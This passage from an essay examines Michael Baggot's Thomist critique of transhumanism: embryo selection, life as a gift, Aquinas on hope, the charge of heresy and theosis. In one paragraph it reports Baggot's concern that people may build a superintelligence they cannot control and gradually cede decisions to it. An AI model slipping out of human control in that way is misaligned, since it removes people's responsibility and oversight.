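An objective standard does not guarantee protection either. Aristotle had one but believed that some people were slaves by nature. Baggot partly recognises this. Following Tham, he writes that only people with the virtue of justice will end eugenics, because they will give everyone their due regardless of physical, mental or genetic condition.

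Future children cannot consent, so Baggot has a stronger case against Savulescu's procreative beneficence than against the freedom Sandberg defends. As Baggot describes it, parents would follow the principle by using in vitro fertilisation and genetic tests to choose among their embryos. They should look for traits that are useful in many ways of living, such as intelligence, memory, humour, impulse control, empathy and fairness. Because it favours such widely useful traits, the principle is more than simple subjectivism. Baggot would be glad for any child to have impulse control, which is a good start towards temperance, and fairness, which is a good start towards justice, but he objects to parents selecting embryos to get them.

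Selecting an embryo also differs from editing one. A child whose parents edited her as an embryo may later resent what they did to her. Parents who choose one embryo out of five have not altered the child they get. A different embryo would have become a different child, so she cannot complain that she would have been better off without the selection. Only the other four embryos could be harmed, so in this case Baggot's charge that the strong are shaping the weak depends on his belief that embryos are persons.

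Savulescu claims to avoid metaphysics, but Baggot rightly says that he is not neutral. Because Savulescu tolerates the destruction of embryos, he must assume that they are not persons. Baggot's own verdict depends on the assumption that they are. Anderson and Tollefsen defend that assumption by arguing that each of us is a living organism that begins at conception and whose capacities take time to develop. A newborn puppy, for example, is already a dog although it has never chased a cat.

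One familiar objection is that an early embryo can still divide into twins and so may not yet be one individual. Another is that a person begins to exist only with some capacity for consciousness. Aquinas himself thought the embryo has lower kinds of soul before God creates the rational one (I, q. 118, a. 2). Thomists who believe personhood begins at conception usually reply that he relied on mistaken biology.

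Anderson and Tollefsen also have an argument that does not require embryos to be persons. They think parents who conceive in a laboratory adopt, at least for a time, a manufacturer's attitude to their child. Clinics grade embryos from A to D and speak of "spares". Anderson and Tollefsen accept that these parents go on to love their children, and that couples who conceive through sex may have the same attitude. A defender of in vitro fertilisation will then ask why parents cannot use a laboratory without adopting it. Anderson and Tollefsen answer that the only thing anybody intends in the laboratory is to produce a child. That seems too quick a judgement about a couple who have wanted for years to welcome one.

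### Life as a gift

The political philosopher Michael Sandel opposes designing children but does not think this view requires belief in God. In *The Case Against Perfection*, he observes that an athlete's talent is not wholly his own doing, "whether he has nature, fortune, or God to thank for it". Parents who appreciate this will be more willing to accept a child they did not design.

The bioethicist Arthur Caplan replies that a gift requires a giver and that nature is not a plausible one. Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher, argues that if there is no God, life can only be a gift from one's parents, and asks whether we wouldn't all prefer parents who tried to make it as good as possible. Baggot thinks this reasoning leads to procreative beneficence. He thinks Caplan and Singer's reasoning is consistent but their premise, that God does not exist, is false. They give up the idea that life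 is a gift, while he keeps it and concludes that Sandel's argument needs a Creator.

This shows only that Sandel may have to choose between believing in a Creator and giving up the metaphor. Baggot argues for a Creator in his paper on the technocratic paradigm, drawing on Aquinas's metaphysics. He argues that the things around us need not have existed, so something must keep them in existence, and he identifies this cause with God. A sceptic may accept that each thing depends on others and still doubt that the whole world depends on anything. She may also object that a cause is a giver only if it intends to give.

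The existence of a giver does not mean that we should leave the gift as it is. A man who inherits his grandmother's house can mend the roof and add a room without being ungrateful. Baggot accepts this and draws on the secular bioethicist Erik Parens, who finds that some people approach enhancement out of gratitude for what they have received and others out of a responsibility to shape it. Baggot wants Thomists to approach it with both.

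The Vatican's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas* (2026) has since taken up the subject in a section on the gift of life in the face of transhumanism. It rejects the idea of the body as biological material to be "remodeled at will", which leaves room for changes that people have better reasons to make. Baggot still needs the two tests to tell which changes those are.

A non-believer can accept much of this. She can agree that health, knowledge and friendship are good for people, and can check Austriaco's claim about LDL against the medical evidence. She may also find the agency test persuasive, since Anderson and Tollefsen support it with a thought experiment by a secular philosopher, Robert Nozick. He imagined a machine that would give you the experience of writing a great novel while you floated in a tank. Most philosophers who consider it would rather not plug in, because they want to do things, not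 just feel as if they had done them.

She can also keep part of Sandel's argument. A pianist did nothing to earn his good ear, so he has reason to be modest and to help people with worse luck, whether or not anyone gave it to him. Baggot could object that luck gives her no reason to treat her nature as a guide. She might answer that her nature can guide her without a giver, because losing her health or her ability to reason would be bad for her either way.

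## Technological immortality and Christian hope

Baggot's two tests for enhancement concern goods that people can enjoy in this life, such as health and friendship. He also thinks people should ultimately hope for a share in God's life after death, a view that non-believers will find harder to accept. Many transhumanists hope that technology will end aging and perhaps death. Baggot admires the desire to live longer but doubts that technology could ever satisfy it.

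### What Aquinas means by hope

Aquinas first treats hope as an ordinary emotion (*Summa Theologiae* I-II, q. 40, a. 1). A person hopes for something if she thinks it is good, in the future, hard to get and possible. She would fear it if it were bad, enjoy it if she already had it, only desire it if it were easy to get, and despair if it were impossible. A patient who joins a trial of a new cancer drug hopes in this sense.

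Aquinas also says that whatever increases our power gives us more hope (a. 5), so he would expect good medicine to make people hopeful. He adds that young men and drunkards are full of hope, because young men have met few setbacks and drunkards do not notice dangers (a. 6).

Hope is also a theological virtue, which means that God gives it and it directs people to him (II-II, q. 17). People with this virtue hope for eternal happiness, which consists in enjoying God, and rely on his help to reach it. Aquinas reasons that an infinite helper can give an infinite good, so people should hope for nothing less from God than God himself (a. 2). They may still hope for lesser things and rely on one another. A sick man can rely on his doctor to help him recover, provided he does not treat her as the source of his final happiness (a. 4).

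The transhumanist's hope fits the first definition well. He wants a life without aging, which would be a future good and difficult to attain, though people dispute whether it is possible. He relies on researchers and tools such as drugs and gene editing, while the Christian relies on God, who works through grace and the virtues it supports. The Christian also expects to stop hoping one day, because the blessed in heaven already have what they hoped for (II-II, q. 18, a. 2). A transhumanist like Max More expects no such end.

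A person can still hold both hopes. The patient in the drug trial can also pray, and she has to choose one hope over the other only if she expects the drug to give her what Aquinas thinks only God can give.

### A secular eschatology

Bostrom writes in the FAQ that transhumanism is not a religion but might serve a few of the same functions, such as giving people a sense of purpose, while relying on science rather than divine intervention. In his 2024 article, Baggot argues that the movement owes much more to religion than Bostrom suggests. He calls it a secular eschatology, meaning a secular account of the final destiny of persons and the world.

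The word "transhuman" comes from Dante's *Paradiso*, a poem about heaven. Dante wrote that he could not describe passing beyond the human, and Henry Francis Cary's 1814 translation called the experience "that transhuman change". Dante likened himself to Glaucus, a fisherman in Greek myth who became a sea god after eating a herb, a comparison that would also suit a transhumanist.

Baggot finds other precursors in Roger Bacon, a thirteenth-century friar who sought an elixir of life, and Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox philosopher who wanted people to take control of evolution. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin predicted that a worldwide network of machines would join human minds and bring about a union with God that he called the Omega Point. The biologist Julian Huxley then continued the project of overcoming human limits without the religion.

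Some of these links are stronger than others. Huxley knew Teilhard and wrote the introduction to the English edition of his best-known book, so they certainly exchanged ideas. The link to Roger Bacon is weaker, because people would want to live longer without his influence.

Baggot's strongest testimony comes from the writer Meghan O'Gieblyn. At Bible school she learned that history passes through a series of eras and ends in a millennial kingdom. After she lost her faith, someone gave her a book by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, in which evolution also passes through eras and ends in a "singularity", when intelligent machines transform the world and people can live on as uploads. O'Gieblyn eventually decided that transhumanism was "a secular outgrowth of Christian eschatology" and demanded at least as much faith as the religion she had left.

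A belief can have religious origins and still be true, just as the periodic table is sound even though chemists learned a good deal from alchemists. Baggot could hardly disagree, since he believes the Christian originals are true. But the religious origins of transhumanist expectations do cast doubt on the claim that transhumanists reached them by reason alone. Someone who believes in the singularity because it satisfies a longing that her church used to satisfy should look at the evidence again. O'Gieblyn's story shows that this can happen, but it has little bearing on a biologist who expects a drug to slow aging in people because it did so in mice.

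### A god made by engineers

Catholic News Agency's *What is transhumanism?* (2025) includes More's complaint that religion has debased humanity. More takes this idea from Ludwig Feuerbach, a nineteenth-century philosopher who thought people invented God by projecting their own ideals onto him. Baggot applies Feuerbach's theory to artificial intelligence.

In January 2025, Baggot discussed transhumanism on a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned about powerful AI, in the episode *Michael Baggot on Superintelligence and Transhumanism from a Catholic Perspective*. The host reminded him of Kurzweil's quip that God does not exist yet. Baggot replied that a created creator is a contradiction, but that the joke expresses a real longing for someone wiser and more powerful than we are. He thinks people who looked to an AI for salvation would be making an idol and projecting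 their defects onto it along with their ideals.

Baggot does not expect AI systems to become conscious, but he thinks people may build a superintelligence they cannot control. He thinks it would be more dangerous because, not being human, it would have no conscience to restrain it. He suspects people would lose control gradually, by handing over one kind of decision after another to machines that seem more objective than they are. He wants people to keep responsibility for those decisions, above all in war, even where a machine might be more capable.

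### The charge of heresy

In May 2025, Baggot spoke on a panel called "Transhumanism: The Last Heresy?" The Institute for Human Ecology's announcement, *Transhumanism* (2025), called the movement a "modernist, Gnostic heresy". The Gnostics were ancient sects who thought the material world was a prison and that special knowledge could free them from it. According to Plasterer, Baggot compared transhumanists to the Manichaeans, who believed that spirit was good and matter evil, and to the Pelagians.

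Pelagius taught around the year 400 that people could live without sin through free will. Augustine replied that without God's grace they could not even want the good as they should, and the Church sided with Augustine. Baggot thinks transhumanists repeat Pelagius's mistake by expecting to save themselves.

The comparison between transhumanism and Pelagianism is only partly right. Pelagius told people to try harder, but transhumanists who favour moral enhancement think that trying harder often fails, because evolution gave us brains that are bad at self-control. On this point they are closer to Augustine, though they expect help from technology rather than grace. Pugeda (2024), in *Should We Consider Transhumanism as Pelagianist?*, focuses on moral enhancement and sees a danger in placing human autonomy above grace.

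Another speaker on the panel, the neuroscience researcher Wael Taji, put the theological complaint more precisely when he said transhumanists want "perfection without any repentance". If a treatment made a cruel father gentle, he would still have to ask his children to forgive him. A secular transhumanist can agree, though she will think the children's forgiveness is enough.

The comparison with the Manichaeans applies to fewer people. Baggot acknowledges that transhumanists care a great deal about the body at first, but says they turn against it when they hope to leave it behind. This might describe some people who want to upload their minds, but not someone who lifts weights and takes statins to live to 120.

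Calling a view heretical also gives people outside the Church no reason to reject it. Bostrom does not claim to teach Christianity, so he cannot be distorting it. The label is more useful to Catholics, who can use it to see which of their old arguments might apply.

### Progress without a destination

In his 2022 article, Baggot responds to More's call for endless improvement by arguing that people need an ideal to guide their progress. He quotes Brent Waters, who writes that without a set destination there are only more and more horizons, and our efforts to order the world meander.

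The economist Amartya Sen has a good answer to arguments of this kind, which is that we can find out whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mont Blanc without knowing that Everest is the highest mountain. Likewise, More can tell that a healthy knee is better than an arthritic one without any idea of a perfect human being.

Baggot could reply that you do need to know what height is. He thinks the goods that fulfil human nature are the equivalent standard for comparing ways of living. This is reasonable, but it shows only that More needs a standard, not a destination.

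Aquinas expects people to reach perfect love of God in heaven and to work towards it on earth. Baggot bases his comparison with More on the earthly work, which allows for daily progress and for relapses. He notes that when Catholics say monks and nuns live in a "state of perfection", they mean only that these people have committed themselves to a life that helps them grow.

The idea of endless progress also appears in Christian thought. Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop, thought that because God is infinite, a soul could grow closer to him forever, and that perfection consisted in this growth. Baggot could therefore accept More's picture of an endless journey, but he would still object that More's traveller can change direction at will.

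### Longer life and eternal life

In June 2026, in *Why the pope wants to 'disarm' AI*, an episode of the American radio programme On Point, Baggot said that it was good to extend both life and health, but that transhumanists were "settling for too little". He argued that they want more of this life, while Christianity offers a higher kind of life, including to people who cannot afford to have their bodies frozen.

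Aquinas thought that even Adam would have needed a remedy for aging. The fruit of the tree of life would have restored his strength, but only for a time (I, q. 97, a. 4). Then he would have had to eat it again, or God would have taken him into a spiritual life. On this account, a long and healthy life on earth is good but was never meant to be the last stage.

Aquinas follows the philosopher Boethius in defining eternity as the possession of endless life all at once (I, q. 10, a. 1). Only God is eternal in the full sense, but people who see God share in his eternity. Eternal life therefore differs from a very long life. A man who lived for a million years would still live one day at a time, with most of his life either over or yet to come, and he could still die in an accident.

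This hope also includes the body. In Baggot's account, Christians hope to rise again as rational animals whose bodies no longer suffer. He said on the podcast that their deepest hope is not for a disembodied existence "whether in the cloud or elsewhere", which also excludes the popular idea of heaven as a place for souls alone. Baggot thinks uploading would fail because it would only make a copy, but even a successful upload would not be what he hopes for.

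Baggot's complaint that transhumanists settle for too little is persuasive only if something greater is available. If there is no God, a thousand healthy years may be the best that anyone can get, and it would be odd to refuse them because they are less than heaven. Even if God exists, a person could have the thousand years first. So the complaint is no reason to refuse a treatment for aging, and Baggot does not use it as one. The Catholic News Agency explainer raises a more practical worry, that people who expect digital immortality may find it harder to accept that they will die. That may be true, but this psychological claim needs evidence.

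### Leo XIV on human limits

Pope Leo XIV has since taken up the same subject. In December 2025, he criticised promises of "immanent immortality" (Catholic News Agency, 2025), a phrase Baggot had used the year before. In his encyclical on artificial intelligence, *Magnifica Humanitas* (Vatican, 2026), he takes a position very close to Baggot's. He writes that people find an authentic "more than human" in God's grace, and cites Aquinas's view that grace raises people beyond the capacity of any created nature.

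Leo, however, is warier of perfection than Baggot. He thinks that treating the human being as "something to be perfected or surpassed" makes it easier to regard some lives as less worthy. Baggot thinks Thomists and transhumanists share the aim of human perfection. The two men may not disagree in substance, since Leo is criticizing a purely technical kind of salvation. But Leo also writes that a life that renounced all suffering and limitation "would no longer be human". Baggot thinks that even drastically enhanced people would be human, so he has to read this as a remark about how they would live, not about their species.

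Baggot has discussed the encyclical publicly more than once. In a mid-2026 Council on Foreign Relations webinar, *Pope Leo XIV and Human Dignity in the Age of AI*, he said that Leo's warning made him think of companies that use AI to screen embryos for height or IQ. In his view, they sacrifice the rejected embryos to an idea of what humanity should become. He also agreed with Leo that we often flourish through our weaknesses. People who need help can learn humility, he said, and those who give it learn to love.

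In November 2026, Leo returned to the theme at a university in Chiclayo, Peru. *Pope Leo slams trans, posthumanist ideology, urges followers to embrace life* (Stevenson, 2026) quotes him as saying that a limitation is "not a manufacturing defect" but "the very condition of human grandeur". He was not telling the students to refuse medical treatment, as surgeons had removed part of his own right lung the month before.

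His praise of limits is still hard to reconcile with Christian hope. He writes in the encyclical that eliminating suffering entirely would also extinguish love and desire. Yet Christians hope for a heaven where everyone loves without suffering. Suffering therefore cannot be necessary for love, though it may be how people learn to love on earth.

Baggot's remarks on the podcast suggest a solution. He agrees with transhumanists that something is badly wrong with the world, and says God did not originally create people to suffer. He can therefore treat disease as a defect to cure and our dependence on God and one another as a limit to accept. A transhumanist will ask why aging should not count as a disease, and Aquinas's account of the tree of life gives Baggot little reason to deny that it should.

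### Theosis and the religious transhumanists

Baggot offers transhumanists theosis, a share in God's life, as a better version of what they want. Aquinas says that only God can give it, just as only fire can set something alight (I-II, q. 112, a. 1). People who receive it do not become God. An old Christian comparison is iron in a furnace, which glows and burns like the fire but is still iron. On earth, theosis consists mainly of growing in virtue and responding to the Holy Spirit, so people have to cooperate with it. God completes it in heaven, where they see him.

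Cannon, the Mormon transhumanist, strongly agrees that people need theosis. His main objection is that Baggot writes as if transhumanism were secular. The 2024 article mentions Fedorov and Teilhard but almost completely ignores today's religious transhumanists, such as the Mormon and Christian associations and the Terasem movement. Baggot does call transhumanism "largely" secular, but Cannon replies that Baggot still often generalises about the whole movement.

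The omission matters because Baggot contrasts relying on technology with relying on grace, while Cannon expects God to use both. Plasterer reports that when a religious transhumanist raised the question at the 2025 panel, Baggot saw "a lot of room for common ground". He was happy to call people co-creators as long as they remembered they depend on God, and he rejected only the idea that they create themselves.

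Baggot also cannot object to Cannon merely because technology is material. Aquinas believes that God gives grace through material things, such as the water of baptism (III, q. 62, a. 1). A Thomist would say that the water works because God chose it, and that people cannot invent new sacraments. Cannon could accept this and still think, as Baggot does, that curing diseases is part of the work God has given people.

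Cannon and Baggot disagree more seriously about God. Cannon is a materialist who thinks people have the potential to become God. Baggot believes that God is the uncreated source of everything else and that no creature could become that, with or without technology.

Other Christians have looked for a middle position. Mørch (2026), in *Is Moderate Transhumanism Compatible with Christian Faith?*, discusses the Catholic theologian Benedikt Paul Göcke, who argues that Christians can support a moderate transhumanism because its goals do not replace their hope for the world to come. *Christian Hope and Transhumanism* (2025), an article in *Christian Bioethics*, uses Aquinas's account of hope to examine the programme of the transhumanist organisation Humanity+. It considers whether Christian and transhumanist hope might be compatible to a limited extent, but concludes that Christians cannot share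 transhumanist hope because what transhumanists hope for would not be good for humanity.

That verdict is harsher than Baggot's. He could accept it for uploading, but he thinks longer, healthier lives are good for people. He would do better to judge each transhumanist hope separately, as he does with enhancements.

### Whether hope needs an ultimate end

The radio host Meghna Chakrabarti put a secular objection to Baggot. Leo defines the common good as the social conditions that help people reach fulfilment more easily, and many technologists would say they are working for this when they try to eradicate disease. Someone developing a malaria vaccine hopes that fewer children will die, and does not seem to need a belief about the final purpose of human life to see that this is worth hoping for.

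Aquinas thinks that whatever people want, they want for the sake of an ultimate end, though they need not always have it in mind, just as a traveller does not think of his destination at every step (I-II, q. 1, a. 6). The researcher may answer that she has several ends, including her work and her family, and has never found that they form a single end. Baggot would not want her to suspend work on the vaccine while she settled the question.

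Baggot told Chakrabarti that a life still has dignity when "our best tools fail us", and that people can keep growing in patience and courage. A non-believer can say the same to a patient whom no drug will save, but Baggot can also tell the patient to hope for eternal life, if he is right that God offers it.
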